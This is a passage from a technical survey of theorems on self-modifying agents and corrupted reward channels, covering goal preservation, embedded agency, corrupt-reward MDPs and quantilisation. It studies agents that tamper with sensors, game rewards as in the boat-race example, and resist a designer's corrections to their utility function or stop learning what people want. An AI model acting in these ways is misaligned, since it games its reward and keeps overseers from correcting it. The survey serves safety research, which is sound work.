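Theorem 14 generalises the first row. Utilities never exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. A hedonistic agent that installs the constant utility function reaches this maximum whatever its history and world action. The result also holds if the agent predicts its later behaviour correctly, because its new utility function assigns maximum utility to whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, much like the agent in Statement 6. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

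Theorem 15 covers the second row. If two policies act identically in the world and differ only in a single self-modification, the ignorant agent expects the same percepts and later actions from both, so it gives them the same value. It therefore has no motive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident.

### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued informally that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Theorem 16 gives conditions under which this is true. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ maximises realistic value, then after every history that the agent actually reaches, its current policy $\pi_t$ acts as well as $\pi_1$ would have:

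$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big).$$

The subscript 1 means that the original utility function $u_1$ does the scoring.

The proof is by induction. At the first step the claim is true by assumption. Suppose that $\pi_t$ acts optimally and takes the world action $\check a_t$, and consider a successor $\pi_{t+1}$ that would act badly after some percept $e'$. The agent could take the same world action and install $\pi_1$ instead. Its utility at this step and the probabilities of the next percepts would be unchanged. $\pi_1$ does at least as well as $\pi_{t+1}$ after every percept and strictly better after $e'$, so

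$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_1 + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_1\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[u_1 + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_1}_1\big].$$

An optimal $\pi_t$ would therefore not choose $\pi_{t+1}$.

The strict inequality requires the agent to give $e'$ a positive probability, which the model assumes for every percept. If the agent considered a percept impossible, it could install a successor that behaved terribly after that percept without lowering its expected utility. The proof also assumes that percepts and utilities do not depend on past modifications. Without this assumption, installing $\pi_1$ instead of $\pi_{t+1}$ might change what happens in the world.

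Theorem 16 still allows harmless changes. A chess agent could rewrite itself to choose the same moves faster. It could even adopt the constant utility function if its future self happened to break every tie in favour of strong moves, because the value would then be 5 in both columns of the table. This is an advantage over a utility function that penalises all self-modification, which would also block useful changes unless the designer listed them as exceptions, and that may be hard.

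Under Theorem 16, the agent keeps the utility function it starts with, even a bad one. The chess agent's $u_1$ is the reward it receives, so it may still alter the chess program to report a win. Likewise, a realistic robot whose utility is its sensor reading will keep that utility function and cover the sensor.

### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012 as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model a policy $\pi$ maps a history $h$ to a pair $\langle a', \pi' \rangle$, an action and the next policy, and its value is

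$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha').$$

This is a realistic value function, since the new policy $\pi'$ controls the future while the old $u$ scores it. The proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, Hibbard shows that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ always selects itself.

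His proof works by contradiction. If switching to some $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$, it would be strictly better after at least one possible observation. At the resulting history, $\pi'$ would then choose an action and a next policy with a higher value than the pair chosen by $\pi^*$. This is impossible because $\pi^*$, by definition, chooses the pair with the highest value.

The third assumption is important because it settles every tie in favour of staying the same. Proposition 4 shows only that a non-modifying optimal policy exists. Other optimal policies may modify themselves, and the proposition does not limit what they change into. Everitt and colleagues note that even an ignorant agent has a non-modifying optimal policy, since it is indifferent between modifying itself and not. The proposition therefore cannot be used to distinguish a safe design from one that may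 wreck itself by accident. Theorem 16, by contrast, covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

Hibbard also argues that his result would not stop an agent from improving its model of the world, because the agent judges a model by how well it explains past observations, and the definition of the agent already includes this kind of learning. By contrast, the agent evaluates a change to its utility function by predicting its consequences.

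His tie-breaking rule resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Ring and Orseau note that this safeguard would not stop such a machine from using the delusion box. A reward seeker could correctly prove that using the box increases its expected reward.

### What the proofs assume

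Everitt and colleagues give the agent more power over itself than a real machine would have, since it can make any change it can name at any step. This strengthens Theorem 16, because an agent that declines every harmful change would also decline the few that a weaker machine could make. They also assume that the agent already knows which of its actions modify it and what each change does, which makes the theorem less applicable to real machines. A real robot would have to learn that plugging itself into a particular terminal rewrites its goals, and it might learn this by plugging itself in. Everitt and colleagues say the next step for the theory is to include a general ability to learn such consequences.

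The assumption that percepts do not depend on modifications also excludes many realistic cases. If an operator inspects the robot's code and switches it off when she finds an unauthorised change, the change affects what the robot sees next. The same is true if she rewards the robot for accepting an update. The model also leaves out changes that people make to the agent, so it does not cover the situation in Statement 6.

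A realistic agent is also hard to correct. If the designer makes a mistake in $u_1$ and tries to fix it, the agent will resist, because a corrected successor would achieve less utility as measured by $u_1$. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. An agent that sometimes explores by acting at random may also remove the randomness, since random actions usually lower expected utility.

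### When the environment computes the agent

In both models so far, something outside the world runs the agent's program. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed this separation between agent and world in two stages. They first defined a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are stored in the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy that will actually run. Such an agent can predict that people will update its code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot do this, even in principle.

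They also observe that no reward-seeking agent can then be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent $\pi$, some environment always gives reward 0 to $\pi$ and reward 1 to every other agent. An agent could avoid the traps discussed earlier by luck, since they depend on an action, but this environment gives the agent no reward because of its code, whatever it does. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, also by Orseau and Ring (2012), considers agents whose memory the environment can alter, and shows that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

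In the second stage, the environment also does the computing. The value of a sequence of agent states becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

where $\rho$ describes the environment and $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight. There is no maximum over actions inside the formula. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which the programmers select from all programs up to a given length. After that, the laws of the environment determine everything, including how much computing time the agent gets.

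Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed local rule. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, called the "heart", survives. Other patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program would have to detect and avoid them. The utility function need not appear anywhere inside the agent, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may soon disappear. A theorem such as Theorem 16, about an agent that edits its own utility function, is hard even to state in this model. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

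A machine that ran inside its world would also have limited means of checking its successors, whereas the realistic agent simply knows what each one is worth. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that approve a self-modification only if they can find a proof about it. The abstract released by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two ways in which naive designs fail in one model based on formal logic:

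- In the procrastination paradox, the agent puts off an important task for ever. If it can prove that its successor will see to the task, it need not act now, and the successor can reason in the same way about the next one.
- In the Löbian obstacle, the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent cannot use its own system to vouch for a successor that relies on the same system.

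### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI faces a more basic obstacle, because it lies outside its own hypothesis class. Its mixture contains only environments that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than any of them, so no environment in the mixture can contain an exact copy of AIXI. AIXI also treats its actions as free inputs that nothing in the world explains. An agent with this view of itself usually has the ignorant value function of the three.

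In their 2025 paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct repair, an agent they call joint AIXI. It applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will see. If $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence and $w_i$ is its prior weight, then its weight after the agent takes action $a_t$ is

$$w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

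The agent's own action now counts as evidence about the world. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, robots like it work 90 per cent of the time, and under the second, 10 per cent. As soon as the robot works, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9. AIXI would leave both at 0.5 until it saw the next percept. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what taking it would reveal.

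Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple world in which the reward at each step equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem on sequence prediction to show that, for some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this rule. The probability it assigns to the rewards so far goes to zero, whereas AIXI's ordinary mixture always assigns them at least a fixed positive probability because this rule is one of its hypotheses.

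The failure depends on the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which happens because some of its programs stop printing. If these probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns any deterministic computable environment whose percepts never stop, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this extends to environments with chance events. It is also not known whether the original joint AIXI would ever fail in practice, because in the proof an adversary picks the actions, and the agent's own policy might never produce such a sequence.

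Reflective AIXI avoids the mismatch by enlarging the hypothesis class to include the agent itself. Both the hypotheses and the agent are programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because one such oracle is limit-computable. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that improves itself.

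*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published in November 2025, extends self-prediction to worlds with several agents. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, which include its own policy as well as its surroundings. To predict one another reliably, two such agents need hypothesis classes that contain each other's real policies. Simply adding the missing policy does not work, because when the first agent adds the second's policy to its class, its beliefs change, and so may its own best policy. The second agent must then add this new policy, which may change its behaviour in turn. The paper ends this regress with the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This prediction model can reason about universes containing agents that use the same model.

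The new framework changes what counts as rational behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always makes the agent's policy somewhat informative about its environment, because a universe containing similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

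Self-prediction could provide part of what Theorem 16 assumes. An agent that learns to predict its own actions could also learn that a certain command changes its later behaviour, so it would no longer be ignorant in the sense of Theorem 15. But these embedded agents still maximise expected reward, so better self-knowledge would help them protect whatever produces a high reward signal, which could be a covered sensor.

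## Theorems about finite MDPs with corrupted reward

UCRL2's regret bound guarantees that the robot learns to cover its sensor but does not measure how much useful work the robot gives up. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) introduced the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) and proved bounds on how much true reward various agents can lose in it.

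### True reward, corruption and regret

A CRMDP is a finite MDP with a set of states $S$ and a true reward function $\dot R$, to which the modeller adds a corruption function $C$. In state $s$ the agent receives the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where the sensor works, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. For the robot, $C_{\textit{open}}$ changes nothing and $C_{\textit{covered}}$ turns every reward into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it never sees $\dot R$. Its policy may use the whole history of states, actions and observed rewards.

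Regret now counts true reward. If $\dot G_t(\mu, \pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps in the CRMDP $\mu$, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi).$$

A robot that always keeps its sensor covered has a regret of 0.6 per step. The agent is given only a class $\mathcal{M}$ that contains the true CRMDP, so Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the highest value of $\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi)$ over all $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$.

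The model covers several kinds of error. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game scores well by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it never wins a race. A third case is an agent that hijacks its reward channel. The model represents each case as a set of states where $\hat R$ and $\dot R$ differ, but does not include the reason they differ. The theorems therefore apply to the boat-racing example, although the agent's behaviour there is not wireheading, and they do not distinguish an agent that sabotages its sensor from one that wanders into a faulty spot.

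Ordinary noise is easier to deal with because it averages out over repeated visits. In a CRMDP, the robot observes the same false reward every time it visits the shower, so it learns nothing by returning.

### No free lunch

Suppose instead that the designer wants the sensor covered, perhaps to keep dust off the lens. The true reward is 1 in *covered* and 0.4 in *open*, but a fault makes the sensor read 0.6 in *open*. The robot then observes the same rewards as in the original world, 0.6 when it works and 1 when it covers the sensor. If it covers the sensor on a fraction $f$ of its steps, its regret per step is $0.6f$ in the original world and $0.6(1-f)$ in the new one. These add up to 0.6, so the robot loses at least 0.3 per step in at least one of the worlds.

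Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general theorem by giving every CRMDP $\mu$ a mirror image $\mu^-$, with the same states and transitions but with

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

The observed reward in the mirror image is $C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, the same as before. A policy therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Write $G$ for its total in $\mu$ over $t$ steps, so that its total in $\mu^-$ is $t - G$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The best total in $\mu^-$ is then $t - m$, and

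$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) + \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu^-, \pi) = (M - G) + \big[(t - m) - (t - G)\big] = M - m.$$

The right-hand side is the largest regret that any policy could have in $\mu$. For the $\mu$ that maximizes it, every policy has regret of at least half that maximum in at least one of $\mu$ and $\mu^-$. The theorem requires a class that contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with evenly spaced reward values from 0 to 1 so that $1 - r$ is always permitted.

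With many states, the worst-case regret is higher than this factor of one half suggests. Suppose an agent can move freely among $n$ states and the sensor reads the same in all of them. In the long run, there is some state where the agent spends at most $1/n$ of its time, and this could be the only state with a true reward of 1. Its regret per step is then at least $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 for a hundred states. Choosing states uniformly at random achieves this bound.

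Here the robot cannot find out which world it is in, however often it covers and uncovers the sensor, because the worlds differ only in something it never observes. In the earlier example with the jammed cover, it could find out by looking at the sensor once.

### Limits on corruption

The no-free-lunch theorem allows any relation between true and observed reward, so it is hardly surprising that observed reward is useless. To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues restrict the corruption:

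- The designer guarantees that the states in some set $S^{\text{safe}}$ are free of corruption. The agent's home laboratory might be one.
- At most $q$ of the remaining states, $S^{\text{risky}}$, are corrupt. The agent may know $q$, but not which states they are.

They also define an "easy" environment, which meets three conditions. It is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. In every state, the agent has an action that keeps it there. For every threshold $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more. The third condition excludes worlds where no agent could identify the only good state because it is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents can rarely stay wherever they like outside toy problems. They make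 the environment easy partly so that a failure in it is more damning.

A more obvious restriction would be that true and observed reward never differ by more than some small $\varepsilon$. They reject it because it fails in every example that motivated the model. For example, the shower's true reward may be 0 when its observed reward is 1.

### When reward serves only as evidence

Even in an easy environment with only two corrupt states, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost everything. Take ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and let the agent move directly from any state to any other. After looking at them all, it settles in the state that shows 1.0. But that state's true reward may be 0.1, while the state that shows 0.1 may really pay 1.0. Only two states are corrupt, and the true rewards are still spread evenly, so this world satisfies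 every assumption. The agent earns 0.1 per step where 1.0 was available. With $|S^{\text{risky}}|$ states instead of ten, its long-run regret per step is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}.$$

The paper's CR agent (for "corrupt reward") has the same worst-case regret, even though it maximises expected true reward and uses observed rewards only to update its prior over the CRMDPs in the class. Once it has seen every state, it has no more evidence to collect, so it stays in the state with the highest expected true reward. Under some priors, a perfect observed reward is a sign of corruption, and the agent might choose the state with observed reward 0.9 instead. But the class contains another CRMDP, with the same observed rewards, in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with observed reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0.

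The proof works for almost any prior, because it requires only that some set of observed rewards leaves the agent with a single favourite state. The exceptions are highly uniform priors that produce ties.

This does not make the CR agent irrational. If every pair of the ten states is equally likely to be the corrupt pair, regardless of the readings, the state that shows 1.0 is uncorrupted with probability 0.8, and going there is a reasonable choice. Worst-case regret does not depend on this probability. It is still a reasonable measure because where faults occur is often related to the agent's preferences. An inflated reading attracts the agent, so it is much more likely to end up at a faulty sensor that reads too high than at one that reads too low.

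Value reinforcement learning also treats reward as evidence, but the theorem about it concerns only the motive to tamper with a sensor. The CR agent has no such motive either, yet it fails because it cannot find out which sensors work.

### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If it observes a false reward of 1 in the shower, no observation made elsewhere can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a CRMDP with decoupled feedback, where the agent in state $s$ receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$, which may be blank, about a randomly chosen state $s'$. Every report received in an honest state is true or blank, but any report received in a corrupt state may be false, whichever state it describes.

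The smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. A pair such as (0, 1) gives the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ in that order, and # marks a blank.

| Kind of feedback | Reports in $s_1$ | Reports in $s_2$ | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that false reports had come from both states, which the limit on corruption forbids. With ordinary feedback, either state's report about itself may be false, so the agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require both reports to be false.

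The example works because the two reports agree. If they disagreed about a state, the agent would have one vote on each side and could not tell which to believe. The general theorem therefore requires either a trustworthy witness or a guaranteed majority. An agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each state $s'$, it can receive reports about $s'$

- from at least one safe state, or
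- from more than $2q$ states.

In the second case, at most $q$ reports are false, so at least $q+1$ give the true value. For example, if three states are corrupt, reports from seven states are enough.

The agent also has to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues let it wander at random. If the diameter is $D$ and there are $|A|$ actions, then in any $2D$ steps it has a probability of at least $1/(2|A|^{2D})$ of reaching a given state. Once there, it hears about a given $s'$ with probability $1/|S|$. Adding up the expected waiting times for all $|S|^2$ pairs gives at most

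$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3$$

steps. For ten states, four actions and a diameter of 2, this is about two million. An agent that planned its route would need far fewer, but the proof requires only a finite number.

After that, the problem is an ordinary MDP with a known reward function. An agent that explores first and then runs UCRL2 has regret that grows more slowly than $t$. The CR agent's regret therefore does too, by an argument like the one Hutter used for Bayesian agents.

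### Four ways to learn what people want

Everitt and colleagues apply this condition to four methods. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and the agent act in the same world, and the agent infers the person's reward function from the person's actions. An agent that learns from stories learns values from news reports, novels or films. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully.

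| Method | Where the agent can learn about a given state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if no risky state is corrupt |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | A few steps away, where a person chooses whether to go there | Often not |
| Learning from stories | Wherever the agent can hear a story | Yes, if there are more than $2q$ such places |
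| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | In the laboratory, from a supervisor | Yes, if the supervisor can judge every state |

Some researchers had argued informally that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is immune to corruption, since the agent treats what it sees as evidence and gains nothing by falsifying it. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. In $s_2$, the agent always sees the person trying to stay there, yet half the time the world moves to $s_1$. The person may like $s_2$ and succeed in staying only half the time, or the agent's sensors may misread the person in $s_2$, who is trying to leave and succeeds half the time. Both explanations fit everything the agent sees, and $s_1$ offers no evidence about which state the person prefers. If the agent considers accurate sensors more likely, it stays in $s_2$ permanently, even though the person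 may prefer $s_1$. This failure requires a more contrived setup than a broken reward sensor does, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners.

The favourable conclusions about stories and supervisors apply to faulty sensors, where the error depends on the agent's location, but not to errors in the source. If every storyteller has the same prejudice, the agent hears the same false report everywhere, and a majority vote confirms it. A supervisor may also misjudge a situation, even in a perfectly secure laboratory. Everitt and colleagues note that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies if all states may be corrupt in a consistent way, and they recommend combining several sources. They observe that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

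*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also relies on outside judgement, using human preferences between pairs of policies to correct a faulty reward function. The method's regret bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the preferences reflect the true reward.

### Quantilisation

When extra feedback is expensive or unavailable, an agent that sees only the observed reward can still reduce its worst-case regret by choosing at random among options with high reward, instead of always taking the one with the highest. Jessica Taylor called this idea quantilisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to maximising expected utility. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market, for example, might crash the market while doing so.

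Taylor's quantiliser samples from the top-scoring fraction $p$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely as it was under that distribution. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, an agent that samples from the top 1 per cent causes one at most once in ten thousand. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to start from human behaviour. Someone who writes a reward function may overlook some possible failures, but is unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make.

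The version for CRMDPs samples states instead. It visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Assume an easy environment in which every state is risky. If $N$ states pass the threshold, at most $q$ of them are corrupt, and the rest truly pay at least $\delta$. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta(1 - q/N)$. In an easy environment $N$ is at least $(1-\delta)|S|$, which gives

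$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

A higher $\delta$ means a better reward in honest states but fewer states to choose from, so a corrupt one is more likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - \delta = \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and both factors then equal $1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

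If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. With 1 per cent it is 0.19, and with 10 per cent it is 0.53.

The published proof has a small gap. It applies the assumption that high rewards are common to observed reward, but the assumption is about true reward, and a corrupt state may have a high true reward and a low observed one. The bound still holds. Let $K = (1-\delta)|S|$, so that at least $K$ states have true reward at least $\delta$. Suppose that $a$ of these states are corrupt and have observed reward below $\delta$, and that $b$ other corrupt states have observed reward at least $\delta$ but true reward below it, with $a + b \le q$. The chance of picking a state with true reward at least $\delta$ is then at least $(K-a)/(K-a+b)$. At the chosen threshold, this is lowest when $a = 0$ and $b = q$, where it equals $K/(K+q)$, which is more than $1 - q/K$.

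In a world with 2,000 states, two of them corrupt, the reward maximiser and the CR agent can have a regret of 0.9995 per step, against 0.06 for the quantiliser. But 0.06 is an average over very different outcomes, because the quantiliser chooses only once, from at least 64 states. It may have a 3 per cent chance of picking a corrupt state, where it could earn almost nothing for ever, and otherwise it earns at least 0.968 per step. Few designers would accept a 3 per cent chance of reaching the corrupt state if it involved lasting harm instead of merely a low reward.

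The threshold is also easy to misuse. *Embedded Agency* says that raising it seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the same world, raising $\delta$ increases the observed reward but lowers the guaranteed true reward, from 0.94 at $\delta = 0.968$ to 0.89 at 0.99, 0.5 at 0.998 and zero at 0.999. The guarantee is zero at 0.999 because the only two states left may both be corrupt. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilising agent has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds a successor.

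Simpler kinds of randomness do not give the same protection. Suppose that one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of 0.9, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. So does a softmax agent, which takes each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. A quantiliser with a threshold of 1/2 picks between the two states with equal probability, so its expected true reward is 0.45 per step.

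When an agent cannot stay in one place, it has to choose among policies, and many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general quantiliser therefore tracks which states each policy's reward comes from. A state's contribution to a policy is its observed reward multiplied by the fraction of time the policy spends there. A set of states supports the policy at level $\delta$ if each of them contributes at least $\delta$ divided by the size of the set. For example, if a policy cycles through four states and two of them give a reward of 1, each of those two contributes 1/4, so together they support the policy at level 1/2.

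The agent collects as many such sets as it can without overlap, picks a state at random from their union, and follows the policy that this state supports. It is therefore more likely to choose a policy that draws on many states, and a few corrupt states can do less damage to such a policy. If the union contains $N$ states, the regret per step is again at most $1 - \delta(1 - q/N)$. The proof assumes that each policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting state. If the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards, $\delta$ has to be close to 0 and the guarantee is weak. The method is also impractical because the agent has to evaluate every fixed policy, and with 25 states and four actions there are about $10^{15}$ deterministic ones.

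Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent in a small gridworld, where it earned more true reward on average than ordinary learners. In the boat race, circling the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so they speculate that a quantiliser could give up that extra score and choose from many ways of winning.

Related methods exist for language models. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model, trained to predict human judgements, selects the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising such a score too hard must make the answers worse, and proposes a way to tune the strength of optimisation. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds random noise to the selection. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the average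 error in the selected answer grows without limit as $n$ increases under ordinary best-of-$n$, but levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ with noise of scale $\sigma$. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed, whereas the quantilisation bound holds wherever the corrupt states are.

### Where the proofs need finitely many states

The mirror-image argument does not depend on the number of states. With infinitely many, the maxima over policies and worlds may not be attained, but suprema can replace them. The positive results do depend on the number of states. Majority voting itself needs only a finite $q$, but the agent must also visit every state from which it needs a report, and the bound on its exploration time grows with $|S|^3$. The step from known rewards to low regret uses UCRL2's bound, which also grows with $|S|$.

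Quantilisation depends on finiteness in three ways. The agent visits every state, samples uniformly from a finite set, and has a guarantee that depends on the fraction $q/|S|$. That fraction depends on how the designer divides the world into states, as well as on the world itself. Suppose a house has 1,000 states and only the shower is corrupt, which gives a bound of 0.06. If the designer divides the shower into 100 states, one for each water temperature, then 100 of 1,099 states are corrupt and the bound rises to 0.51, even though the house is the same. Taylor's base distribution avoids this problem by assigning weight to behaviour directly, but someone has to supply the distribution. Everitt and colleagues leave the case of infinitely many states open.

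### Other assumptions about corruption

Instead of limiting the number of corrupt states, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward varies smoothly and corruption does not. The designer supplies a distance $d$ between states such that

$$|\dot R(x) - \dot R(y)| \le d(x, y),$$

and corrupt states must violate this inequality more than honest ones do when observed reward replaces true reward. The agent ranks the states by how badly they violate it and discards the worst offenders until the rest are consistent. In one of their gridworlds, a corner shows a reward of 11 next to cells that show 6 and 7. A difference of only 1 is possible over one step, so the agent discards the corner's reading. It then uses the lowest value consistent with the honest cells, which is 6 and happens to be correct. If some optimal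 policy never enters a corrupt state, an agent that maximises these repaired rewards has no regret at all.

The robot with the removable cover would escape detection. Its true rewards of 0.6 and 0 differ by 0.6, so any valid distance between its two states is at least 0.6. The observed rewards of 0.6 and 1 differ by only 0.4, which is less than that distance, so they look smooth. The method finds isolated false readings, but an agent that distorted its rewards gradually over a large region could avoid detection.

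Other work concerns agents whose reward is sometimes missing. In a monitored MDP, a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. For example, the monitor could be a human supervisor who sometimes leaves the room. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) gave the first bound on how much experience an agent needs in this setting when there are finitely many states. Their algorithm is optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. This pessimism could discourage the agent from looking for missing rewards, so a second learning process sends it to places where it might observe them.

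Some monitored MDPs remain unsolvable because a reward the agent can never observe might be the best or the worst available. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an extreme, "hopeless" case in which every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the observations, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the best guaranteed result, so their agent rejects an action with an unobservable outcome even if that outcome would be highly rewarding.

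They also assume that the monitor is truthful, so it may hide a reward but never falsify it. If the cover blanked the robot's sensor, their agent would assume a reward of 0 there and go back to work. A cover that makes the sensor read 1 violates the assumption. An agent that could identify its corrupt states might treat their readings as missing and use the same method, but identifying those states is the hard part.

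Recent work on corrupted rewards in MDPs often assumes that the corruption is random or temporary. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner whose reward at each step comes at random from either the true distribution or an adversary, so repeated visits provide uncorrupted samples from every state. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) considers a language model that learns from test results, where an error sometimes swaps pass and fail for a whole group of answers. If this happens with probability $p$ and tests score every answer, the expected learning signal is multiplied by $1-2p$, so it keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half. The paper notes that this result depends on this flipping rule and does not hold for faulty verifiers in general.

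Other theorists set a fixed limit on the total amount by which the adversary may alter rewards and transitions, as *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) explains. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound in which the term due to corruption grows with the square root of that total. These results suit interference that is brief or that repeated sampling can expose. The robot's cover makes the reading wrong by 1 in the same direction on every step, so the total corruption would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

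## Theorems about MDPs whose reward function can be changed

In a CRMDP, the corruption is fixed in advance and the agent cannot alter it. In a related group of models, the agent's actions can change the reward function itself. The results about these models concern whether an agent gains anything by tampering, rather than bounds on its regret.

### Why a history-based model needed states

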